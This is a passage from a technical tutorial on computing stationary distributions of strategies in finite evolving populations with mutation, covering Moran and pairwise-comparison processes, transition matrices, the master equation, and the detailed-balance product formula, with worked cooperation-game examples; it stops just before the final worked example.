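# Computing the stationary distribution of strategies in finite populations with mutation

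## Background: imitation, mutation and long-run behaviour in a finite population

Evolutionary game theory is the study of populations whose members interact, earn payoffs that depend on what the others do, and over time adopt the strategies that earn higher payoffs. In a finite population, chance also affects which strategies spread. If individuals occasionally switch strategy at random as well, the mix of strategies keeps changing, but over a long enough period the population spends a definite share of its time in each possible mix. These shares make up the stationary distribution, and for populations of moderate size a computer can calculate them exactly from the probabilities of single changes in the mix.

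### A game, a population and two kinds of change

A strategy is a rule of behaviour, and a game fixes what each player earns for every combination of strategies. A small cooperation game comes from Allen and Tarnita (2012), in *Measures of success in a class of evolutionary models*, where each player either cooperates or defects:

| | against a cooperator | against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator earns | 6 | 4 |
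| A defector earns | 7 | 5 |

This table is called a payoff matrix. A defector earns one more than a cooperator against either type of opponent, yet each member of a population of defectors earns 5, which is less than the 6 they would each earn if all cooperated. A game with this structure is called a Prisoner's Dilemma.

In a population of Z individuals, each has one of the two strategies and interacts with everyone. An individual's payoff is its average over these interactions. Allen and Tarnita use Z = 10 and, to keep the formulas short, count an individual among its own opponents. With five cooperators and five defectors, a cooperator then earns 5 and a defector 6.

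Strategies spread because individuals copy successful ones. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2009) gives this a genetic and a cultural interpretation. In the genetic interpretation, a strategy is inherited, payoff is reproductive success, and copying means having offspring. In the cultural interpretation, people observe others and imitate those who do well. Neither requires anyone to reason about the game. The selection intensity, β, is how strongly payoff differences influence who gets copied; at β = 0, payoffs have no effect.

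Imitation can only spread strategies that somebody already uses, but mutation can introduce others. With probability μ, the mutation rate, an updating individual picks a strategy at random instead of copying. In biology this represents an error of inheritance, and in a social setting it may represent an experiment or a mistake.

In an infinite population, chance in individual encounters averages out, so a deterministic equation can describe how the strategies' shares change. The best known is the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Defectors in the game above always earn more than the average, so under this equation the share of cooperators falls towards zero.

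Ten individuals are too few for the averaging to work. Suppose they follow a Moran process: at each step one individual reproduces, with probability proportional to its payoff, and its offspring replaces an individual chosen at random. The offspring mutates with probability 0.1, and a mutant is equally likely to take either strategy. With five cooperators and five defectors, Allen and Tarnita's formulas give a probability of 0.27 that the next step adds a defector, 0.23 that it removes one, and 0.50 that nothing changes. Selection accounts for the difference of four percentage points, and the remaining change is random. Even without mutation, a lone cooperator's strategy has a 3.7% chance of eventually taking over a population with nine defectors. The chance for a lone defector's strategy among nine cooperators is 19%. Both figures would be 10% if payoffs made no difference.

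### The population as a Markov chain

The configuration of a population is the number of individuals using each strategy, for instance five cooperators and five defectors. With two strategies, a population of Z individuals has Z + 1 configurations, from zero to Z cooperators. These counts fully describe the population as long as everyone meets everyone else. On a network, the description would also have to include each individual's position, so there would be many more possible states.

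A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state. The population fits this definition because its present configuration determines all payoffs and therefore all chances of being copied. A transition probability, such as the 0.27 above, is the probability of going from one configuration to another in one step.

What happens in the long run depends first of all on whether there is any mutation. Without it, the population ends up uniform, with everyone using the same strategy. To see why, take any mixed configuration and any strategy present in it. As long as β is finite, even a poor strategy has some chance of being copied, so a run of luck could carry that strategy through the whole population. Since the number of configurations is finite, there are a number of steps T and a probability δ > 0 such that every mixed population becomes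 uniform within T steps with probability at least δ. The probability that it is still mixed after kT steps is therefore at most

$$(1-\delta)^k,$$

which shrinks to zero as k grows. Once the population is uniform, there is nothing else left to copy. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, use a bound of this kind, and Allen and Tarnita prove the same outcome for a broad class of two-strategy models that includes populations on networks.

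Although the theorem implies that the population eventually becomes uniform, this can take a very long time. In a coexistence game, each strategy does better when it is the rarer one, so selection keeps pushing the population back towards a mixture. Traulsen and Hauert report that the average time to uniformity in such games grows exponentially with population size and with selection intensity. A large population playing such a game will therefore look permanently mixed.

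Without mutation, the final state of the population also depends on where it starts. A population that starts with nine cooperators and one defector will end in full cooperation more often than one that starts with one cooperator and nine defectors. Any division of probability between the two uniform configurations is stationary, so there are infinitely many stationary distributions and no reason to prefer one of them.

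### Why mutation gives a single stationary distribution

Any positive mutation rate changes this, because the population can then get from any configuration to any other. Allen and Tarnita prove it by supposing that the Z individuals are replaced one after another, each time by a mutant with the strategy needed for the target configuration. After Z steps the population has reached the target. This sequence is extremely unlikely, but its probability is above zero. Payoffs and selection intensity change that probability but never make it zero.

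The starting point therefore loses its influence. Suppose two populations follow identical rules, but one starts with all cooperators and the other with all defectors. Whatever their current configurations, there is some chance that they will have the same one Z steps later. That chance recurs without end, so they eventually coincide. From then on the same probabilities apply to both, so only one long-run distribution is possible.

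Write $\pi_s$ for the probability that this distribution gives to configuration s, and $X_t$ for the configuration after t steps. Two statements then hold, whatever the start:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} P(X_t = s) = \pi_s, \qquad \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{\text{number of steps up to } T \text{ spent in } s}{T} = \pi_s .$$

The left-hand statement concerns a single late moment. If we ran a thousand separate populations for long enough and then stopped them all at once, about $1000\,\pi_s$ of them would be in configuration s. The right-hand statement concerns one population followed for a very long time, and $\pi_s$ is the share of that time it spends in s (the equality holds with probability one). The first reading suits an experimenter with many short-lived groups, while the second suits a historian of one society.

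In the chain's stationary distribution for the Prisoner's Dilemma with ten individuals and a mutation rate of 0.1, the population is all defectors 28% of the time, all cooperators 7% of the time and mixed the remaining 65%. On average, 3.2 of the ten individuals cooperate, although defection always gives the higher payoff. Doubling the mutation rate to 0.2 reduces the all-defector share to 12% and the all-cooperator share to 4%, and the most common configuration becomes nine defectors and one cooperator.

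The population keeps changing even though the probabilities are stationary. Sandholm, in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, points out that a chain of this type visits every configuration infinitely often. A deterministic equation can therefore follow a large population closely over any fixed period but not forever, because the population will eventually reach configurations that the equation rules out. The stationary distribution, in turn, can be a poor guide to short periods. If the population takes a million steps to get from one region of configurations to another, a record of ten thousand steps will mostly reflect where it began.

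### Where the approach comes from

The first model of this kind came from genetics. In *Random processes in genetics* (1958), Moran modified an earlier model by Sewall Wright, in which a whole generation is replaced at once, so that births and deaths happen one at a time. He obtained an exact distribution for the number of copies of a gene when mutation runs in both directions. According to Gaeta (2024), in *On some dynamical features of the complete Moran model for neutral evolution*, most of the later literature on the Moran model leaves mutation out, so the version many readers know is one in which the population always ends up uniform. The extension to games, where reproduction depends on who else is in the population, dates from 2004.

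Economists and game theorists came to random switching by asking whether a strategy would last. Their standard test was the evolutionarily stable strategy, one that a small group of mutants cannot displace. Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, objected that this test does not capture long-run stability when random shocks keep arriving. They proposed the stochastically stable set, roughly the states where the population is still found as the noise approaches zero. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, applied similar reasoning to a finite number of players and found that continuing mutation drastically reduces the set of equilibria. Young (1993) studied players who respond to incomplete information about past play and occasionally err. He found that when errors are very rare, one way of coordinating typically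 prevails almost all the time.

The imitation processes described above behave differently in that limit. Fudenberg and Imhof attribute this to the number of mutants needed to upset a uniform population. In the economists' models a single mutant is not enough, and as mutation becomes rarer the population spends nearly all its time at the more robust equilibrium. Under imitation one mutant may be enough, as the lone cooperator's 3.7% chance illustrates. Several uniform configurations can therefore keep a positive share of time however small μ becomes, and those shares depend on the relative frequency of different kinds of mutation.

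### Two timescales

All of these limits assume that mutation is rare relative to some other process. *From invasion to replacement* (Sant and Valentić, 2026) describes a Moran process with two types and no payoff differences. The population is uniform until a mutant appears. The mutant's descendants multiply for a while and usually die out, which is a failed invasion. After some number of failures, an invasion succeeds, the population becomes uniform in the other type, and the process repeats from there. This history depends on how long a mutant type takes to spread or vanish and how long a uniform population waits for its next mutant.

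Both are easy to put numbers on when payoffs make no difference. From Gaeta's formula for the process without further mutation, a single mutant's line spreads or vanishes after an average of

$$Z\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{Z-1}\right)$$

steps, which is about 518 for Z = 100. That average covers two very unlike cases. Ninety-nine mutants in a hundred disappear, after some 420 steps on average. The one that takes over needs Z(Z − 1) = 9,900 steps, by Traulsen and Hauert's formula for the time to a successful takeover. The wait for a new mutant, meanwhile, averages 1/μ steps if μ is the probability that an offspring has the other type. Sant and Valentić's expression for the stationary distribution then yields the share of time that the population of 100 is mixed:

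| Mutation rate μ | Average wait for a mutant | Share of time mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10,000 steps | 5% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 39% |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 98% |

In the first row, nearly every invasion ends before the next begins. In the last row, new mutants arrive while earlier ones are still spreading, and the population is hardly ever uniform. In the middle row, about ten further mutations occur during a typical successful takeover, and the population is mixed for well over a third of the time, even though 1,000 steps is longer than 518.

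Selection changes only the first of these durations. A mutant with a large advantage takes over faster, so invasions overlap less. In a coexistence game they overlap far more, because a mutant that avoids early extinction can persist for a time that grows exponentially with Z. Even a tiny mutation rate may then keep the population mixed most of the time.

Fudenberg and Imhof show that when invasions stay separate, the time spent away from uniform configurations shrinks in proportion to μ. It is then enough to follow jumps from one uniform configuration to the next. When invasions overlap, this simplification leaves out the configurations where the population spends most of its time. Invasions already overlap in the ten-person Prisoner's Dilemma at a mutation rate of 0.1. Half of all mutations produce the strategy the offspring would have had anyway, so a uniform population waits 20 steps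 on average for a mutant. Without payoff differences, a lone mutant's line would take about 28 steps to take over or die out.

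## Writing down the transition probabilities

When invasions overlap, the calculation needs the probability of every one-step change between configurations, including mixed ones. A modeller lists the configurations, calculates what each strategy earns in each one, chooses a rule for how individuals update, adds mutation, and assigns the remaining probability to no change. The ten-person Prisoner's Dilemma is again the example, now with β = 1, μ = 0.1, five cooperators, and five defectors.

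### Listing the configurations

With d strategies, a configuration is a list of d counts, $i_1,\dots,i_d$, that add up to Z. The number of such lists is

$$\binom{Z+d-1}{d-1}.$$

There are 11 possible configurations for ten individuals and two strategies, 5,151 for a hundred individuals and three strategies, and 176,851 for a hundred individuals and four strategies. If only one individual can change strategy in a step, each configuration has at most d(d − 1) neighbours, where d is the number of strategies. That is two neighbours for two strategies and six for three.

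Counting the players who use each strategy is enough only when players with the same strategy are interchangeable. In *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026), players contribute different amounts to a common pot, so it matters who cooperates as well as how many do. A state must then record each player's choice, so ten players with two strategies have 1,024 states instead of 11. For this reason, Foster and colleagues compute exact results for at most eight players and simulate larger populations.

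### Payoffs in each configuration

Write $a_{UV}$ for what strategy U earns against strategy V. If everyone plays everyone else and payoffs are averages, an individual using U earns

$$f_U=\frac{(i_U-1)\,a_{UU}+\sum_{V\neq U} i_V\,a_{UV}}{Z-1}.$$

The −1 appears because individuals don't play against themselves. Allen and Tarnita's simplification, which counts an individual among its own opponents, gave a cooperator 5 and a defector 6 in the example. Without self-interaction, a cooperator earns 44/9 ≈ 4.89 and a defector 55/9 ≈ 6.11. The gap grows from 1 to 1.22 because a defector has one more cooperator among its opponents than a cooperator does. In a population of 100, the gap would be 1.02.

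In small populations, whether individuals can play themselves can change which strategy is more common. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, give an example where A earns 10 against A and 3 against B, while B earns 11 against A and 1 against B. If individuals can play themselves, A is more common at every population size. If they cannot, B is more common in populations of up to 17, the two are equally common at 18, and A is more common from 19 up.

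Many models of cooperation use games for groups of N players. An individual's payoff then depends on the N − 1 co-players it happens to meet, and $f_U$ is an average over all the groups it could end up in. If $n_V$ of the co-players use strategy V and the game then pays $a_U(n_1,\dots,n_d)$, the average is

$$f_U=\sum_{n_1+\dots+n_d=N-1}\frac{\binom{i_U-1}{n_U}\prod_{V\neq U}\binom{i_V}{n_V}}{\binom{Z-1}{N-1}}\;a_U(n_1,\dots,n_d).$$

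The fraction is a hypergeometric probability. Its denominator counts the ways to pick N − 1 co-players from the other Z − 1 individuals, and its numerator counts those that give the stated mix. For N = 2, it reduces to the pairwise formula.

Sampling is without replacement because a group consists of N different individuals. Once one cooperator has joined, fewer cooperators are left to fill the other places, and the focal individual cannot be its own co-player. In an infinite population, both effects vanish and the simpler binomial probabilities apply.

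Suppose, for example, that groups of five form at random to play a public goods game. Each cooperator pays 1 into a pot, the pot triples, and all five share it equally. In a population of five cooperators and five defectors, a cooperator has 4 × 4/9 ≈ 1.78 cooperating co-players on average and earns 0.67, while a defector has 4 × 5/9 ≈ 2.22 and earns 1.33. Binomial sampling would give both of them two cooperating co-players and payoffs of 0.8 and 1.2, so the defector's advantage would be 0.4 instead of 0.67. With 100 people in the same proportions, the correct advantage is 0.42, which is close to the binomial value.

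In that game the average number of cooperators is all one needs, since payoffs rise in a straight line with it. Other games require the whole sum. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions*, study cooperators, defectors and excluders, who pay to watch the group and expel defectors. A single excluder changes what everyone in the group earns, so the chance of having none matters. For a cooperator in a population of ten with two excluders, the probability that none of its four co-players is an excluder is

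$$\binom{7}{4}\Big/\binom{9}{4}=\frac{35}{126}\approx 0.28,$$

whereas the binomial formula gives 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41.

When nobody uses a strategy, its payoff formula has no meaning. A program can set the payoff to any number, because the copying rules below always multiply an absent strategy's payoff by zero.

### The pairwise comparison rule

An update rule turns payoffs into probabilities of change. Under the pairwise comparison rule, one random individual considers copying another. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, gave it the form that most later work uses, with the Fermi function of statistical physics as the probability of copying. Liu and colleagues use the following version for the probability that a U-player becomes a V-player in one step:

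$$T_{U\to V}=(1-\mu)\,\frac{i_U}{Z}\,\frac{i_V}{Z-1}\,\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(f_U-f_V)}}+\mu\,\frac{i_U}{(d-1)Z}.$$

The formula follows from the order of events within a step. One of the Z individuals is chosen to update, and with probability $i_U/Z$ it is a U-player. With probability 1 − μ it does not mutate and instead picks a role model from the other Z − 1 individuals, which is a V-player with probability $i_V/(Z-1)$. It copies the role model with the Fermi probability. The product of these four probabilities is the first term. With probability μ the updating individual mutates, and since it is equally likely to take any of the other d − 1 strategies, it becomes a V-player with probability 1/(d − 1). This gives the second term, which depends on neither the payoffs nor $i_V$.

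The Fermi probability is one half when the two payoffs are equal. If the role model earns 1 more, the probability is 0.52 at β = 0.1, 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.99995 at β = 10. The probability of copying someone who earns 1 less is one minus these values, so at β = 1 an individual still adopts a worse strategy in 27% of such comparisons. Multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, so a value of β is hard to interpret without the payoffs.

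In the example, defectors earn 1.22 more than cooperators. A cooperator therefore copies a defector with probability 0.772 and a defector copies a cooperator with probability 0.228. This gives

$$T_{C\to D}=0.9\cdot\tfrac{5}{10}\cdot\tfrac{5}{9}\cdot 0.772+0.1\cdot\tfrac{5}{10}=0.243,$$

$$T_{D\to C}=0.9\cdot\tfrac{5}{10}\cdot\tfrac{5}{9}\cdot 0.228+0.1\cdot\tfrac{5}{10}=0.107.$$

The probability of staying in the same state is one minus the sum of the probabilities of all the moves, which here is 0.65. Of this, 0.40 comes from steps where the role model has the same strategy as the updating individual, and 0.25 from comparisons that end without copying. In a uniform population, only mutation can change the state, so each of the other d − 1 strategies appears with probability μ/(d − 1) and the population stays the same with probability 1 − μ.

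These probabilities fill a matrix with one row and one column per configuration. Papers differ on whether the rows represent the starting state or the destination. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (2026) defines $T_{ij}$ as the probability of going from state i to state j, so each row sums to one. Liu and colleagues write the destination first, so each column sums to one. Code that mixes the two conventions will solve the wrong equation without producing an error message.

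Other copying probabilities can be used in the same formula. *Stochastic differential equations for evolutionary dynamics with demographic noise and mutations* (Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert, 2012) lists two: one half plus a constant times the payoff difference, and the role model's payoff divided by the sum of both payoffs. The constant in the linear version must be small enough to keep the probability between zero and one. The Fermi function needs no such restriction, which is one reason it is popular.

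### Moran and Wright-Fisher processes

The Moran process has no comparison step, and payoffs act on it through fitness, which sets each individual's chance of reproducing. For two strategies, Hindersin, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, give the probability that the number of A-players rises from i to i + 1 as

$$T_{B\to A}=\frac{Z-i}{Z}\left[(1-\mu)\,\frac{i\,\omega_A}{i\,\omega_A+(Z-i)\,\omega_B}+\mu\,\frac{(Z-i)\,\omega_B}{i\,\omega_A+(Z-i)\,\omega_B}\right],$$

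where $\omega_A$ and $\omega_B$ are the fitnesses. The factor in front is the chance that a B-player dies. Inside the brackets, either an A-player reproduces faithfully or a B-player has a mutant child. Swapping the two strategies gives the probability of a fall. With more than two strategies, the second part of the bracket becomes μ/(d − 1) times the chance that the parent uses anything other than A.

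The modeller must also specify how payoff determines fitness. Fitness can be a constant plus β times the payoff, but then β must be small enough to keep fitness positive when payoffs are negative. Hindersin and colleagues prefer $\omega_U=e^{\beta f_U}$, which is always positive and gives nearly the same results when β is small.

In Allen and Tarnita's version, fitness equals payoff, so a bonus that everyone receives changes the transition probabilities. If cooperators earn 5, defectors earn 6, and there are equal numbers of each, the next parent is a defector with probability 6/11 ≈ 0.545. If everyone earned 10 more, this probability would fall to 16/31 ≈ 0.516. Under exponential fitness, as under the Fermi rule, the bonus has no effect because only payoff differences matter.

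With exponential fitness, the probabilities in the example are 0.359 for gaining a defector, 0.141 for losing one and 0.5 for no change. Gaining and losing a defector are both more likely than under pairwise comparison, because every Moran step replaces an individual with an offspring, while many comparisons end without imitation.

In a Wright-Fisher process the whole population is replaced at once. Each of the Z members of the new generation independently gets a parent, chosen in proportion to fitness, and may mutate. If p is the probability that one such offspring is an A-player, the number of A-players in the next generation is binomial:

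$$P(i\to j)=\binom{Z}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{Z-j},\qquad p=\frac{(1-\mu)\,i\,\omega_A+\mu\,(Z-i)\,\omega_B}{i\,\omega_A+(Z-i)\,\omega_B}.$$

With more than two strategies, the distribution is multinomial. In the example, each offspring is a defector with probability 0.718, so the population has a 3.6% chance of going from an even split to all defectors in one step.

In the Wright-Fisher process with mutation, every configuration can lead to every other in one step, so the matrix has no zeros. For 100 individuals and three strategies, it has about 26.5 million positive entries. If at most one individual changes per step, as in the Moran process, only 35,451 entries are nonzero, and the matrix is far easier to store. One Wright-Fisher step replaces as many individuals as Z Moran steps, where Z is the population size, so waiting times from the two processes need converting before they can be compared.

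### Conventions that change the result

The definition of μ varies between papers. In the pairwise comparison formula above, a mutant always adopts a different strategy. In other papers, a mutant picks uniformly from all d strategies, including its current one, so the probability of switching by mutation is μ(d − 1)/d instead of μ. This is μ/2 for two strategies and 2μ/3 for three.

Allen and Tarnita's model uses this second convention. If their mutants always switched strategies, a mutation rate of 0.1 would give the results they obtain at 0.2, and the ten-person population would consist entirely of defectors 12% of the time instead of 28%.

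The meaning of the mutation rate sometimes changes within one paper. Antal and colleagues have a mutant choose between both strategies in their pairwise comparison process, but in their Moran process a mutant always switches. Liu and colleagues say that a mutant chooses among the remaining strategies in their formula and among the available ones in their simulation. Read literally, this means that with three strategies and μ = 0.01, individuals switch at a rate of 0.01 in the formula and 0.0067 in the simulation. In the same paper's deterministic equation, μ is the rate towards each of the other two strategies, so the total rate is 0.02.

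To convert a rate from the all-d convention to the always-switch convention, multiply it by (d − 1)/d in a Moran process. For pairwise comparison this is slightly off, because the probability of imitating, 1 − μ, changes as well. There the exact equivalent is

$$\mu'=\frac{\mu\,(d-1)}{d-\mu},$$

or 0.0526 instead of 0.05 for μ = 0.1 and two strategies. With this value, all the probabilities of moving differ between the two versions by one common factor. Such a factor changes how fast the population moves but not the share of time it spends in each configuration.

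The transition probabilities also depend on whether mutation replaces copying or follows reproduction. In Hindersin and colleagues' Moran process, a mutant's strategy differs from its parent's, and parents tend to be fit. In the example, 77% of parents are defectors, so 77% of mutants are cooperators. Under pairwise comparison, a mutant's strategy differs from its own previous one, and half of the mutants are cooperators. Mutation therefore helps the less successful strategy more in the Moran process. If a mutant's strategy is drawn uniformly from all d strategies, it doesn't depend on the parent's, and this difference disappears.

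The choice between Z and Z − 1 has a smaller effect. Dividing by Z means that an individual can pick itself as role model, in which case nothing happens. This multiplies the imitation rate by (Z − 1)/Z but leaves the mutation rate unchanged, so the ratio of mutation to imitation rises by about 11% in a population of ten and 1% in a population of 100. Without mutation, the choice only changes how fast the population evolves. Liu and colleagues divide by Z(Z − 1) in their general formula and by Z² when they calculate fixation probabilities. The switch doesn't affect those probabilities because they depend only on the ratio of upward to downward moves.

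| Process | A mutant picks from | Mutation | Role model, or individual replaced, comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison, Liu and colleagues (formula) | the other d − 1 strategies | replaces imitation | the other Z − 1 |
| Pairwise comparison, Traulsen and colleagues | the other d − 1 strategies | replaces imitation | all Z |
| Pairwise comparison, Antal and colleagues | both strategies | replaces imitation | all Z |
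| Moran, Antal and colleagues and Hindersin and colleagues | the other strategy | follows reproduction | all Z |

### Rules that do not copy others

All the rules so far need somebody to copy. Under introspection dynamics, an individual instead compares its payoff with what it would earn if it alone switched. For interchangeable individuals whose mutants always switch, the transition probability is

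$$T_{U\to V}=\frac{i_U}{Z(d-1)}\left[\frac{1-\mu}{1+e^{\beta\left(f_U(\mathbf i)-f_V(\mathbf i')\right)}}+\mu\right],$$

where **i** is the present configuration and **i′** the one after the switch. The number of V-players no longer appears as a factor, so an individual can take up a strategy that nobody uses. Aspiration dynamics, usually defined for two strategies, puts a fixed target payoff in place of $f_V(\mathbf i')$, and individuals who fall short of the target are more likely to switch. Foster and colleagues point out that under both rules the population can reach every configuration even at μ = 0. As long as β is finite, there is then a single stationary distribution without any mutation.

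For some games, introspection also makes the long-run result very simple. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, consider games where the gain from switching does not depend on what the others do. They prove that the players' strategies are then statistically independent in the long run, so the population behaves like a set of biased coins. If δ is what a player gains by defecting, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the probabilities of mutating to cooperation and to defection, each player cooperates with probability

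$$p=\frac{1-\mu_0-\mu_1}{1+e^{\beta\delta}}+\mu_0.$$

The example game qualifies because defecting earns 1 more against either kind of opponent. At β = 1, each player cooperates 27% of the time without mutation and 29% if both mutation probabilities are 0.05.

Whether players use imitation or introspection can decide whether cooperation prevails. Suppose the whole population plays one public goods game and the multiplier exceeds the number of players. Everyone then gains by contributing, because their own share of the return on their contribution is larger than the contribution itself. A defector still earns more than a cooperator, since both receive the same share but only the cooperator has contributed, so imitators copy the defector. *The Cooperation Ceiling* proves that when every defector earns more than every cooperator and mutation favours neither strategy, cooperation averages at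 most one half under both the Moran process and Fermi imitation. In calculations that excluded equal contributions, none of 28,000 parameter combinations for either rule exceeded one half. Under introspection, 90% of the combinations with a multiplier above the group size did.

The ceiling depends on everyone playing in the same group. If groups of five form at random from 100 people and the multiplier is six, cooperators earn on average 0.15 more than defectors for each unit they contribute, because a cooperator's group always includes at least one contributor. Imitation then favours cooperation as well.

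## Solving the master equation, with an exact formula for two strategies

The master equation uses the single-step transition probabilities to update the probability of every configuration, and the stationary distribution is the set of probabilities that this update leaves unchanged. With two strategies, computing this distribution takes only multiplication, division and one sum.

### Inflow and outflow

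Let $p_i(t)$ be the probability that the population is in configuration i at time t, and let $T_{ii'}$ be the probability of moving from i′ to i in one step of length τ. Liu and colleagues write the master equation as

$$p_i(t+\tau)-p_i(t)=\sum_{i'}\left[T_{ii'}\,p_{i'}(t)-T_{i'i}\,p_i(t)\right].$$

The left-hand side is the change in the probability of i over one step. The first term on the right is the inflow, which is the probability of being in i′ times the probability of moving from there to i. The second term is the outflow from i. The term with i′ = i cancels because staying in i adds equally to both. The equation is exact and holds for every update rule in the previous section, including the Wright-Fisher process.

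A population of four is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose its members play a donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost of 1 to give its opponent a benefit of 3, and a defector does nothing. Each member plays the other three and averages its payoffs. A defector avoids the cost of 1 and faces one more cooperator than a cooperator does, which adds 3/3 = 1 to its average payoff. It therefore earns 2 more than a cooperator, however many cooperators there are.

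Let β = (ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.35, so that β times the payoff difference (cooperator minus defector) is −ln 2. Under the pairwise comparison rule, a cooperator then copies a defector with probability 2/3, and a defector copies a cooperator with probability 1/3. The mutation rate is 0.1 and a mutant always switches. Role models come from the whole population, including the updating individual, as in Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011), in *How small are small mutation rates?* With i cooperators, the probabilities of gaining and losing one are

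$$T^+(i)=0.9\,\frac{i(4-i)}{16}\cdot\frac13+0.1\,\frac{4-i}{4},\qquad T^-(i)=0.9\,\frac{i(4-i)}{16}\cdot\frac23+0.1\,\frac{i}{4}.$$

| Cooperators i | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T⁺(i) | 0.1 | 0.13125 | 0.125 | 0.08125 | 0 |
| T⁻(i) | 0 | 0.1375 | 0.2 | 0.1875 | 0.1 |

For one cooperator, for example, the probability of gaining another is 0.05625 from imitation plus 0.075 from mutation.

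Suppose two of the four cooperate at the start, so that $p_2=1$. In the first step, a probability of 0.2 flows to the configuration with one cooperator and 0.125 to the one with three, which leaves $p_2=0.675$. In the second step, 0.675 × 0.325 = 0.219 flows out and 0.050 flows back from the two neighbours, so $p_2$ falls to 0.505. The changes get smaller with every step until inflow equals outflow in all five configurations.

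### The stationary distribution as an eigenvector

Setting the left-hand side of the master equation to zero gives the condition for this balance. The probabilities of everything that can happen from configuration i, including staying there, add up to one, so the outflow terms sum to $p_i$ and the condition becomes

$$\sum_{i'}T_{ii'}\,p_{i'}=p_i,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbf{T}\mathbf{p}=\mathbf{p}.$$

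An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix multiplies by a number, called the eigenvalue. The transition matrix **T** leaves the stationary distribution unchanged, so the distribution is an eigenvector of **T** with eigenvalue 1. Such an eigenvector always exists. Every column of **T** sums to one, so multiplying a row of ones by **T** gives the same row. This means 1 is an eigenvalue of the transpose of **T**, and a matrix has the same eigenvalues as its transpose.

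With mutation, every configuration can lead to every other, so there is only one such eigenvector up to scale. *Phenotypic Assortment and the Evolution of Cooperation in Finite Periodic Phenotype Spaces* (2026) uses this result, which holds for any finite chain with that property, for a model whose states list every individual's observable trait and strategy. With ten individuals, five traits and two strategies, such a model has ten billion states, so it is far easier to prove that the distribution is unique than to compute it.

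Without mutation, any mixture of the two uniform configurations is stationary, so a program will return an arbitrary one. Foster and colleagues therefore report long-run shares for the Moran process and Fermi imitation only when the mutation rate is positive.

An eigenvector multiplied by a nonzero constant is still an eigenvector, so its entries must be scaled to sum to one before they can be read as probabilities. Software often scales eigenvectors so that their squared entries sum to one, and it may return every entry as negative. For the population of four, a typical output would be 0.721, 0.524, 0.344, 0.229 and 0.186. Dividing each entry by their sum, 2.005, gives the probabilities.

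The layout of the matrix determines which eigenvector to compute. If the columns sum to one, as above, **p** is a right eigenvector, written as a column. Hindersin and colleagues use a matrix whose rows sum to one, so **p** is a left eigenvector, written as a row, and satisfies **pT** = **p**. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) also starts with a matrix whose rows sum to one, but transposes it and computes the right eigenvector, which gives the same result.

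Most software returns right eigenvectors by default. If a programmer forgets to transpose a matrix whose rows sum to one, the result is a vector of equal entries, because multiplying such a matrix by a column of ones gives back the same column. In the example, every configuration would then appear to have probability 0.2. A flat distribution is therefore a reason to check the code, although it is correct at one mutation rate, derived below.

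One can also solve the balance conditions as ordinary linear equations. For zero and one cooperators they are

$$-0.1\,p_0+0.1375\,p_1=0,\qquad 0.1\,p_0-0.26875\,p_1+0.2\,p_2=0,$$

and there are three more. The five equations add up to 0 = 0, because whatever leaves one configuration enters another. One of them is thus redundant, and a solver that expects five independent equations will fail. Hindersin and colleagues get around this by setting $p_0=1$, solving for the other probabilities, and dividing everything by the total. Replacing one equation with the requirement that the probabilities sum to one works too.

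A third method is to apply the master equation repeatedly until the distribution stops changing. Its speed depends on the second-largest eigenvalue, which is 0.946 in the example. The effect of the starting distribution eventually shrinks by about 5% per step and is negligible after 200 steps. In large populations this eigenvalue can be so close to 1 that the method takes far too long.

### Why flows cancel across every link

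If only one individual can change strategy per step and there are only two strategies, the configurations form a line from zero to Z cooperators. Imagine cutting this line between k and k + 1. The population can cross the cut upwards only by going from k to k + 1 and downwards only by going from k + 1 to k. In the stationary distribution, the total probability on each side of the cut stays constant, so the two flows must be equal:

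$$p_k\,T^+(k)=p_{k+1}\,T^-(k+1).$$

Counting crossings in a single long history gives the same result. A population that goes from one cooperator to two cannot make that move again until it returns to one. Over any period, the numbers of upward and downward crossings therefore differ by at most one, and over a long period their frequencies become equal.

This condition is called detailed balance. It is stronger than stationarity, which only requires the total inflow and outflow of each configuration to match. On a line, stationarity implies detailed balance. With three or more strategies, the population can cycle through configurations, and detailed balance generally fails.

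Detailed balance gives each probability in terms of the one before it:

$$p_{k+1}=p_k\,\frac{T^+(k)}{T^-(k+1)}.$$

Starting from $p_0$ and applying this k times yields the product formula,

$$p_k=p_0\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{T^+(j)}{T^-(j+1)},\qquad p_0=\left[1+\sum_{k=1}^{Z}\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{T^+(j)}{T^-(j+1)}\right]^{-1}.$$

The expression for $p_0$ makes the probabilities sum to one. *Non-Gaussian fluctuations arising from finite populations* (Claussen and Traulsen, 2004) uses this approach to find the stationary distribution of the Moran process for any game with two strategies. *Frequency-dependent fitness induces multistability in coevolutionary dynamics* (Arnoldt, Timme and Grosskinsky, 2012) derives the same formula for unequal mutation rates and for fitnesses that depend on the configuration in any way. The formula is exact for every selection intensity, population size and positive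 mutation rate.

### The population of four, worked out

For four individuals, the product formula needs four ratios, one for each link:

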